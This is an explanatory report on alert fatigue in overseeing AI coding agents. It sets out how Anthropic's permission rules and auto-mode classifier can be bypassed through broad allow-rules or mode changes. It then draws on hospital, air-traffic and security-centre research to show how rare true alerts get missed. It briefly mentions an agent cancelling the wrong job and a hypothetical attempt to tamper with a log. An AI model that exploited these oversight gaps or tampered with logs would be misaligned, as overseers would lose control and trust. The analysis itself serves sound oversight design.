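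Anthropic writes the default rules and decides which of them a user can override by asking. An organisation's administrators can use managed settings, which apply to all its staff, to choose the mode in which new sessions start, switch auto mode off, or add hard denies. Users write allow-rules and can change modes with a keystroke.

Users can bypass some of these layers. A user's narrow allow-rule takes effect before auto mode's classifier sees the command, so it can exempt a command the classifier would have blocked. A user can also get around Anthropic's own hard deny by leaving auto mode. Whoever controls the mode therefore has more power than whoever writes any single rule.

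Many users have used their part of this authority. Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. It also gives figures of 43% for rules that allow any Python code and 5% for rules that allow every command, but its wording leaves unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A Python rule is almost as broad as one that allows every command, because the agent can write a program that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. If the figures are shares of all users, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written one that removed most of the protection. If they are shares of users with rules, about a quarter of all users had done so.

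Some 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode. The payroll software company Gusto told Anthropic that fatigue from the prompts was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

When a plant operator shelves an alarm, it comes back after a time limit, but an allow-rule stays in the settings file until someone deletes it. A user can write a rule without anyone else's approval to get through one tedious afternoon, and it can still be in force a year later on a different project.

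The figures don't show how much danger this creates. Some of these users may work on isolated machines, where switching off the prompts is reasonable because an agent can do little damage. Anthropic also published the numbers in a post that promotes auto mode as the alternative.

In auto mode, Anthropic takes back some of this authority by suspending the user's broadest allow-rules, which would let commands skip its classifier. Narrower rules still apply. The settings file doesn't change, and the suspended rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

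### Who should decide?

People disagree about who should control the list partly because they pay different shares of its costs. The cut-off from the previous section was c / (r × L), or the cost of a review divided by the overseer's catch rate times the loss. Now suppose that the person setting the threshold pays for the whole review but bears only a share s of the loss. The threshold that suits them is:

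c / (s × r × L)

The company's cut-off for checking deletions of the retailer's customer database was a one-in-a-million chance that the deletion was wrong. A programmer who would bear only a thousandth of the loss would want to check a deletion only if that chance was above one in a thousand. A customer whose records are in the database spends nothing on the review, so would want an alert whenever there was any chance of a mistake.

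The argument for letting the vendor write the list is that it sees failures across many customers and can fix a rule for all of them at once. Anthropic could hire 1,053 testers and an outside company to attack its classifier, which few of its customers could afford. A vendor's list also saves its customers work. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, and its development process no longer depends on hand-maintained lists of permitted commands.

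But a vendor doesn't know which of a customer's servers matter most, and it gains commercially when agents work without interruption. In the same post, Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. This gives it a reason to prefer a lenient list, although it would also lose customers after a widely reported disaster. Vendors can also change the defaults between versions, as Anthropic did when it stopped blocking pushes to a project's main branch. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

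The deploying organisation knows its own systems, employs the overseers and sometimes has legal duties. It also pays for the reviews and many of the losses, so its interests come closest to the original formula. However, those costs often fall on different departments. A software team with a deadline may want fewer alerts, while the security team would take the blame for a leak. Small firms may have nobody qualified to write a list.

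Users usually know best what they asked the agent to do, and they are the first to notice a useless trigger. Plants consult operators during rationalisation for the same reason. On a personal project, the user may also bear the whole loss, so others have little reason to interfere. On shared systems, the allow-rule figures suggest that users shouldn't decide alone. A user who silences a prompt no longer has to deal with it, but other people may bear most of the resulting harm.

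The people an agent could harm have the strongest claim to protection but the least influence over the list. When Anthropic's agent tried to cancel the wrong job on a shared cluster, the job's owner might have had no say in what the agent could do without asking. Within a company, it is fairly simple to fix this by letting the team that owns a database or cluster decide which actions on it must produce an alert. Customers and the public can't do this, so they depend on regulators, as patients and air passengers do. If they could add triggers freely, the list would soon be too long, because they don't have to read the alerts. Industrial plants have a similar problem when a hazard review adds many alarms at once.

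The plant model suggests giving each of these groups different powers over the list. At the retailer, a buyer could shelve the alert for repeated orders during a holiday sale, and it would return automatically when the sale ended. The finance team would own the trigger for changed bank details, and nobody else could remove it. Anyone could propose a new trigger if they filled in its cause, consequence, response and time limit. A manager who pays for the engineer's hours and answers for the losses would make the final decision. The agent could not change the list, and any attempt to do so would trigger an alert.

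## What have hospitals learned about too many alarms?

Industrial plants mostly count their alarms, but hospitals can also check afterwards whether an alarm was true, because bedside monitors record the patient's heartbeat and blood pressure at the time. Hospitals' electronic records log how clinicians respond to millions of on-screen alerts.

### A month of alarms in intensive care

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm for all 461 adults in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse looking after two patients would hear about 2.6 alarms every ten minutes, a rate considered poor under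 the alarm standard for industrial plant operators.

Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms of six types that warn of abnormal heart rhythms. They examined seven ECG leads, which show the heart's electrical activity from different angles, along with other signals such as blood pressure. When pairs of them rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%.

| Alarm | Number | Share that were false |
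|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (chaotic rhythm, no effective heartbeat) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (fast rhythm from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (a milder version of tachycardia) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (slow rhythm from the lower chambers) | 1,260 | 97% |
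| All six | 12,671 | 88.8% |

The last column, which Drew and colleagues call the "false positive rate", is actually the share of alarms that were false, so precision was about 11%. The study can't be used to calculate a miss rate because the nurses examined only moments when an alarm had gone off.

One patient produced 45% of the alarms judged, which could have distorted the average false-alarm rate. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

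Many true alarms didn't call for treatment either. Of the 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 334 came from a patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients involved died. About one tachycardia alarm in 300 therefore signalled such an episode, and it sounded the same as the others.

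The software often failed to use information it already had. In 91% of the false asystole alarms, a heartbeat was visible on at least one of the seven leads. Only 9% of the false alarms came with a poor signal, so loose or dried-out electrodes were not the main cause.

Staff also left default settings in place when they didn't suit the patient. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat had an average pulse of 130 to 135, just above the default limit of 130. The monitor produced more than 30,000 rhythm and pulse alarms over six days. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the rhythm alarm to a silent message.

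The most common alarm no longer served its original purpose. Monitors reported premature beats from the lower chambers of the heart 854,901 times that month. In the late 1960s, doctors believed that such beats led to deadly rhythms, and nurses had standing orders to treat them. A trial published in 1989 found that more patients died on the treatment than on a placebo. UCSF had silenced these alarms, but the monitors were still producing them 24 years after the trial was published.

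### Deaths linked to alarms

Drew and colleagues describe a death that the press widely reported in 2010. A patient's monitor gave repeated low heart rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. The US agency that investigated concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed.

The Joint Commission (2013), which accredits US hospitals, later published a warning about such cases. It had received 98 reports of alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, according to ECRI, a non-profit that studies medical safety. The patient died in 80 of these events and permanently lost some function in 13. A separate Food and Drug Administration database held 566 reports of alarm-related deaths, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Joint Commission Issues Alert on Medical Device Alarm Safety*.

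Neither count shows how often alarm fatigue causes deaths. Hospitals under-report these events, and an "alarm-related" death may have nothing to do with fatigue. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert 50* also lists similar-sounding devices and unchanged default settings as contributing factors. If a nurse mistakes one device for another, giving them distinct sounds would help more than reducing the number of alarms.

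The Joint Commission made alarm safety a national goal for hospitals in 2014. It remains a goal in the commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which replaced the older set in January 2026. OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025) reports that the new set added no requirements.

### Why clinicians override alerts

Electronic records systems also show clinicians text alerts, for instance when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly. Clinicians override most of these alerts, dismissing them and carrying on. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2006 review that reported override rates between 49% and 96%.

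Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians lack the time or attention to separate useful alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. A hospital would reduce overload by removing uninformative alerts, and desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

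The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The records included 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. If overload was the problem, clinicians with more patients, more complicated patients, more alerts per visit or more repeated alerts should accept a smaller share of alerts. If desensitisation was the problem, clinicians should accept a new reminder often at first and less often over time.

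The results supported part of the overload explanation. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats. But clinicians who saw more patients accepted as large a share of their reminders as those who saw fewer.

A 30% fall is large enough that adding reminders could reduce the total number that clinicians accept. The typical clinician received about three per visit and accepted about 20%. Applying the 30% figure from there gives:

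| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Number accepted per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.49 |
| 6 | 7% | 0.41 |

In this calculation, six reminders achieve no more than one does. Given the study's margin of error, the peak could fall anywhere from two reminders to five. The calculation also assumes that extra reminders cause the lower acceptance, but Ancker and colleagues only compared clinicians with one another. They also found that clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit overload. The researchers suspect that this reflects some difference between the patients, such as how many medicines they took.

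The evidence against desensitisation is weaker. Only six new reminders ran for long enough to test. Acceptance clearly fell for one of them, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because patients who came in late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. But these clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have stopped paying attention to reminders before any of the six appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

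Drug alerts couldn't settle the question because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left almost no room for a decline.

Overriding an alert can be the right decision. The doctor may know that a patient has taken two drugs together for years without trouble, so a warning at every renewal adds nothing. When clinicians had overridden a drug alert once, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient that year. Fatigue could explain this, but so could a sound first decision that still applied. The records can also make clinicians seem to ignore reminders more often than they do. A reminder counted as accepted only if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the suggested orders, so someone who ordered the same test another way would seem to have ignored it.

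Someone has to examine patients' records to tell which overrides were wrong, and Ancker and colleagues could not do that for the more than one million alerts in their study. They cite a smaller study in which experts did examine the records. The only factor it linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts arriving at the same time. This is better evidence of harm than a high override rate, because the experts had separated inappropriate overrides from appropriate ones.

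### A sepsis alert that missed most cases

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. Epic, a company that makes electronic records software, sells hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of it from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. With an alert at any score of 6 or higher, the results were:

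| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Patients had sepsis in 12% of the stays with an alert, less than double the overall rate of 6.6%, and in 5.4% of the stays without one.

Even some of the 843 true alerts were of little use, because clinicians were already treating the patient. Only 183 involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time. The hospital would have had to look into about 38 flagged stays to find one such patient.

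Epic objected that the researchers had set a low threshold, which would be expected to cause more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The low threshold explains the false alarms but not the missed cases, since a higher one would have missed even more. The model was also poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without, which changing the threshold can't fix. Its d′, a measure of that ability, was only about 0.5 at this threshold, and a d′ of 0 is equivalent to guessing.

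Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, but that it relied on billing codes, which give little information about when sepsis began. Billing codes therefore can't show whether an alert comes before the illness is obvious, which is what a hospital needs to know.

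Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, and it outperformed the original at all four. Given a random patient with sepsis and a random patient without it, the new version scored the patient with sepsis higher 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the site, compared with 65% to 84% for the original.

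Most of the alerts were still false. The researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and precision ranged from 13% to 26%. The threshold was a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's.

The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood test made the score reliable. These patients were 30% of Michigan's cases. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42% of all cases there.

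Precision is much lower when each score is counted separately than when each patient is counted once. The figures above treat a whole hospital visit as one prediction, although a typical Michigan patient received 93 scores. When the researchers counted each score and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, they found that staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts for each case of sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap in 31,951 other hospital stays, where precision was 14.5% per patient and 4% per score. The per-patient figure suits a hospital that uses the model to put patients on a watchlist, while the per-score figure is closer to what a nurse would experience if every high score set off an alert.

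Hospitals can silence further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. Wong and colleagues estimated that this would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but that precision would stay low. They did not study whether the alerts reduced deaths.

### One sign or several?

A bedside alarm usually depends on a single measurement, and so do many older rules for calling a hospital's emergency team. Suppose a ward calls the team when a patient's pulse goes above 130 or their breathing rate goes above 30. A patient with a pulse of 115, a breathing rate of 22 and a temperature of 38.4°C would not trigger a call, even though all three signs are abnormal and together may point to a serious infection.

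Britain's National Early Warning Score adds such signs together. In the 2017 version, published by the Royal College of Physicians, staff give points for breathing rate, oxygen level, use of extra oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, alertness and temperature. The patient in the example gets 2 points for pulse, 2 for breathing and 1 for temperature, for a total of 5, which requires an urgent assessment and at least hourly checks. A patient with 7 or more needs continuous monitoring and an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. The score also keeps a single-sign rule, because one very bad reading could otherwise be hidden among several good ones. A patient with 3 points for any one measurement needs a prompt review by the ward's doctors, even if everything else is normal.

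Each total score has a set response, much as industrial plants require one for each alarm. But the score reflects only the last set of observations, which may be twelve hours old for a patient who scores 0.

Hospitals can also prevent false alarms by requiring more than one sign before an alarm sounds. In the UCSF study, one 16-bed unit had about 200 alarms a day for changes in the part of the heart tracing that can reveal a poor blood supply. Only 9% of these changes lasted more than a minute. A real shortage of blood lasts at least that long and shows up on neighbouring leads, so Drew and colleagues suggest requiring both signs.

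The right delay depends on what the alarm is for. A ten-second delay on the tachycardia alarm would have eliminated 85% of the true alarms, but all 12 life-threatening episodes would still have triggered it. With the 30-second delay in the treatment guideline, a patient in cardiac arrest would have gone half a minute without an alarm. Delays work here because most of these episodes end on their own within seconds, whereas an AI agent's wrongful deletion doesn't reverse itself.

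### What happened when hospitals cut alarms

After the study, UCSF silenced its alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm. Guidelines recommend no treatment for that rhythm, and none of the 4,361 alarms had coincided with an emergency call. Drew and colleagues expected this to remove more than 4,000 sounds a month, only about 1% of the total. Breathing alarms were 37 times as common as the silenced ones. Many may have been false, since the researchers often saw a flat breathing trace in patients who were breathing normally, but they had not checked those alarms individually.

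Hospitals don't always agree about which alarms to cut. A project by Whalen and colleagues moved the same rhythm alarm to the highest level so that nurses would be sure to see it. Drew and colleagues criticise this because they saw no reason to disturb staff with a loud alarm for something that patients tolerate well.

Changing default alarm settings and retraining nurses may not be enough to reduce alarm fatigue. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve Alarm Fatigue* describes a 2016 project in a transplant and heart unit that tightened some alarm limits, loosened others, added delays, switched off redundant alarms and retrained the nurses.

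Hospitals can also monitor fewer patients. *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring* cites a study of low-risk patients with chest pain, whose monitors averaged 4.7 alarms an hour. The monitoring changed treatment for 0.2% of them. For the other 99.8%, having no monitor would have been more useful than having one with a better alarm threshold.

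Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital that removed irrelevant drug alerts, after which the share of alerts its pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%. The pharmacists may have paid more attention to the remaining alerts, but removing alerts that people nearly always override lowers the average even if nobody's behaviour changes.

Most of these projects compare a unit before and after a change, which makes it hard to tell what caused the difference. If the patient who produced 45% of UCSF's judged alarms had gone home on the day a new policy began, alarms would have dropped sharply and the policy would have seemed responsible. Hospitals also tend to make several changes in succession. The intensive care unit in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, a 2018 study, had silenced its premature-beat alarms in 2014. In 2016 it lowered its oxygen limit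 from 90% to 88% and lengthened the delay from 10 to 15 seconds. The researchers kept the defaults fixed during the study, but when a unit has already removed its worst alarms, its results can't be used to tell how much the next measure would achieve elsewhere.

Showing that a reduction is safe is harder still. Drew and colleagues cite an analysis in which lengthening a delay from 5 to 15 seconds would have cut alarms by 70%, but it had no data on patient outcomes. A study that does track outcomes needs many patients. In the UCSF units, 3.7% of patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5%, a hospital would need about 3,900 patients before the change and 3,900 after it. Each group would take more than eight months of admissions to all five units. A one-month trial that finds no increase in deaths is therefore weak evidence of safety.

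Researchers don't agree on how to measure alarm fatigue. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, from 2023, reports that most people accept a link between alarm load and fatigue, but that evidence for the link's size is lacking. A German survey, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, found no significant difference in fatigue between nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. But it had only 70 participants, and nurses who find the alarms unbearable may cut their hours or leave.

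Asking staff how tired they are of alerts can also be falsely reassuring. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, some participants said poor alerts caused them less fatigue because they had stopped relying on those alerts. Others complained about timing, such as a prompt that appeared when they opened a patient's chart to do something else. A hospital could fix the timing without removing the alert.

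Newer equipment has not solved the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies of alerts from wearable sensors. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in 4, and staff sometimes switched the alarms off. For drug alerts, another 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, lists remedies such as ranking alerts by severity, requiring a reason for serious overrides, and using software that learns which alerts each prescriber ignores. Studies at single hospitals have shown each to be feasible. The last is risky because a prescriber who has wrongly been ignoring an important alert would stop receiving it.

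## Do false alarms make people ignore true ones?

Many people believe that anyone who hears enough false alarms will stop responding to true ones. Psychologists call this the "cry wolf" effect. Hospital records are a poor test of it because they show that clinicians override most alerts, but not how the same clinicians would have responded to the true alerts if there had been fewer false ones. An experiment can show this because researchers control how often the alarm is wrong.

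### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

An alert system affects people's behaviour when it is silent as well as when it sounds. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to take no action when there is no alert. Meyer introduced the distinction in papers from 2001 and 2004. The retailer's engineer complies when she opens an alert and stops the agent, and relies on the monitor when she does other work because no alerts have arrived.

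In theory, false alarms and misses should affect compliance and reliance separately. The engineer has reason to comply less with alerts when false alarms lower their precision. Misses make silence less trustworthy, so she should rely on it less and read some trajectories herself. If people worked this way, a monitor that raised many false alarms but never missed anything would still let her ignore the agents between alerts.

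### An experiment with an unreliable alarm

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006; journal version 2007) tested this on 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge. The researchers made the gauge hard to read, so students had to work out its value and compare it with a safe range that changed every 30 seconds. In 40 of the 80 trials that counted, the value left the safe range and the student had to press a key.

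One group had no alarm, and another had an alarm that was always right. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also went off in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The last group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
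| Sensitivity to failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Share of true alarms acted on | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Seconds to respond to a true alarm | 0.91 (same trials, no alarm) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

The students with many false alarms still acted on 93% of the true ones, but they took about four times as long as students with a perfect alarm, and longer than students with no alarm. Dixon and colleagues think these students were checking the gauge before they pressed the key. This was sensible, because only 40 of their 72 alarms were real. Even so, they wrongly agreed with 35% of the false alarms.

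False alarms also reduced reliance, which the simple theory doesn't predict. This group's alarm never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. Yet they followed the target less accurately than students with no alarm, even in the seconds before anything had gone wrong, so they were probably still watching the gauge. One possible reason is that people notice a false alarm immediately but may never notice a miss, and so decide that the whole system is unreliable. The interruptions may also have kept drawing the students' attention back to the gauge.

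Misses did not reduce compliance. Students whose alarm usually stayed silent acted on every true alarm. They also watched the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the failures the alarm missed. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses.

That conclusion may not apply to AI agents. The students could make up for a poor alarm by checking the gauge, but the retailer's engineer can't watch 10,000 tool calls a day. She has to treat unflagged calls as safe even if the monitor misses a lot, and nobody else is likely to catch what it misses. The experiment also lasted only about 40 minutes, with a failure every minute on average, so it can't show what happens after months of alerts about rare dangers.

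### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic control offers a test of this question among professionals whose decisions have real consequences. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may soon get too close. According to UXPA Magazine's *Safer Skies*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked specialists to examine its alerts in 2006, after a series of accidents and incidents in which controllers seemed not to have seen or heard them.

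False alerts were an obvious possible reason for air traffic controllers to ignore so many alerts. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at the centres that handle aircraft between airports. But they based these estimates partly on whether controllers had responded, so they might have counted an alert that a controller wrongly ignored as a nuisance. The figures therefore can't show whether controllers were right to ignore so many. An FAA report, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, found that most alerts got no response, but many of these were very brief, and a controller has little reason to act on a warning that has already ended.

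Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked directly for the cry wolf effect. They used radar tracks to examine 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed course and how quickly, and whether the aircraft ended up closer together than the rules allow.

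Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at the facilities with the highest share of false alerts failed to respond to true alerts no more often than controllers elsewhere, and they were no slower. Their aircraft didn't get too close more often either. Their responses should have been the worst if false alerts teach controllers to ignore true ones. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

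The share of false alarms was similar in Dixon's experiment, at 44%, so that share alone can't determine how people respond. The most likely explanation is that controllers were already watching the aircraft. A controller who has seen two planes converging doesn't need to trust the alert, and can quickly dismiss a false one. Training and the fear of a collision may matter too, but the study can't separate these explanations.

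The result is also weaker evidence than the number of alerts suggests. Wickens and colleagues had only five facilities, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Every facility had false alerts, so they could also have missed a delay common to all five.

The study also doesn't show what happens when almost every alert is false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from 11 months of a system covering West African airspace, and experts judged 313 of them false. A controller there could have gone months without a true alert. Someone overseeing agents is closer to that position and might find one true alert in 50. They also usually learn about an action from the alert, so they can't anticipate it as the controllers did.

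### Rare dangers are easy to miss even without false alarms

People can also miss dangers because they rarely see them, which researchers call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The experiment used no alarms, so false alarms can't explain the difference.

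People who rarely find a target tend to give up sooner and demand stronger evidence before they report one. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that low prevalence typically reduces both correct detections and false alarms, which is what a higher criterion would do. Some increase is reasonable. In signal detection theory, an observer who wants to minimise the cost of errors should report a target when the evidence is at least β times as likely with a target as without one:

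β = [(1 − b) / b] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here b is the share of cases that contain a target. If both errors are equally bad, β is 1 when half the cases contain a target and 99 when 1% do. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, β is 1 even at 1%, and the observer should be as willing to report a target as in the first case. A miss can be very harmful in airport security or agent oversight, so people who follow the base rate alone will miss too many targets.

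When targets are rare, people may miss some of them by answering too quickly rather than by failing to see them. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people who were rarely shown a target got used to answering quickly, and they missed far fewer targets when they could correct their answers. But in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people still missed more targets when targets were rare, even if they could correct their answers.

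People may miss a rare kind of target even when they often see other kinds. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from an airport-screening game in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Players found only 27% of the items that appeared in fewer than 0.15% of searches, but 92% of those that appeared in more than 1%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An overseer who sees a leaked password every week might similarly overlook the year's only attempt to tamper with a log.

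Changing a monitor's threshold doesn't make dangerous actions more common. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, and one every ten days is dangerous. With the error rates of auto mode's two-stage classifier, about one alert in 4,800 would be real, for the reason Axelsson described. If the company cut the false alarm rate to a hundredth of that without missing more dangerous actions, the engineer would get about four alerts a day. But 98% of them would still be false, and a true one would arrive about every 12 days. She would have time to read every alert, but true ones would be nearly as rare among them as the tools that people missed 30% of the time.

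Random audits have the same problem. They produce no false alarms, but dangerous actions are even rarer in a random sample of trajectories than among the monitor's alerts.

The size of the effect could be quite different for alerts about agents. Participants in these experiments searched images, usually within seconds, while an engineer may spend three minutes on an alert that points to a specific action. But she still has to search the trajectory for evidence, and she could give up too early.

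### Security analysts

The work of a security operations centre is closer to overseeing agents. Its analysts watch an organisation's computers for attacks. They mostly learn about suspicious events from software alarms, then decide which alarms are real.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes a well-known failure at the retailer Target in 2013. New detection software raised an alarm about malware that attackers were using to steal customers' card data. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Staff had also switched off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. The paper suggests that Target's team may have been sceptical of the alarm, but that doesn't establish that earlier false alarms were the reason.

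Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and 2 disagreed. The 99% in the study's title is one interviewee's estimate of the share of alarms that were false. An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts didn't consider false positives a significant problem.

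The interviews suggest the disagreement is partly about what counts as a false positive. Some false positives are mistakes by the software. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also a command for deleting part of a database, and every sale set off an attack alarm. But analysts said most of their so-called false positives were "benign triggers", where the software correctly detects what it was set up to detect but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. For example, an alarm may report an outdated version of Java that a company has decided to keep. An alert about the retailer's agent logging in with the payments key would also be a benign trigger if the payments team had lent it the key.

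Analysts also trusted some alarms more than others. One said he had little respect for alarms from products that gave no reason for them, but high respect for alarms that combined several sources of evidence. But firms that monitor other companies' networks tended to pass on many doubtful alarms, because their analysts feared fines or looking incompetent if they left out a real one.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. Only 0.01% were linked to a successful attack, while at least 27% concerned failed attacks and 49% were benign triggers. The centre had nine security staff and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, some of which software handled automatically. At three minutes each, even 24,000 alerts would take 1,200 hours to read, so nearly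 all of them would go unread however attentive the staff were.

Many of these alerts were repeats. When an attacker took over one server and used it to attack others, the monitoring software produced about 1,100 alerts, of which 1,069 were for the same kind of login attempt. An analyst who read one of them and blocked the server could safely ignore the rest. Four of the 11 successful attacks in the period could not be detected from the network alerts, even by an analyst who read all of them.

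Few researchers have tested whether security analysts recognise true alarms. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, found 55 relevant user studies, of which 34 relied on interviews and only 7 were field exercises. They cite a literature survey by Tariq and colleagues for the claim that overwhelming numbers of alarms cause fatigue and make analysts less efficient. Much of the research in this area is on building better filters. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, for example, reviews 87 core studies of how AI can filter, rank, connect and explain alerts.

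Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 analysts six real cases from their own centre, four of which the researchers had classed as false alarms. The analysts had 30 minutes and their usual tools. They judged 83% of the cases correctly. Nine of them recognised one of the two true alarms, and ten recognised the other. Daily exposure to false alarms had not made them dismiss everything. But a third of the cases were true alarms, a far higher share than analysts normally see, and the analysts knew they were taking part in a study. The prevalence effect would probably make them miss more true alarms in ordinary work.

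The analysts gave a valid explanation for only 22 of their 60 correct answers. In one case, 11 analysts correctly recognised a false alarm but only one could explain why it was false, and some said the activity had felt normal. Judging by feel will usually be right when most alarms are harmless, but it is a poor defence against an attack that looks like ordinary work.

### Figures from security companies

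Companies that sell security products often quote more dramatic numbers. Cyjax's *How to Solve the Problem of Alert Fatigue* states that people ignore "up to 62% of alerts", citing only "studies". Vectra AI's *Alert fatigue explained* cites a report that 46% of alerts are false positives. The Hacker News' *New Research Reveals* (2025) gives the company OX Security's figure that 95–98% of alerts about weaknesses in applications require no action.

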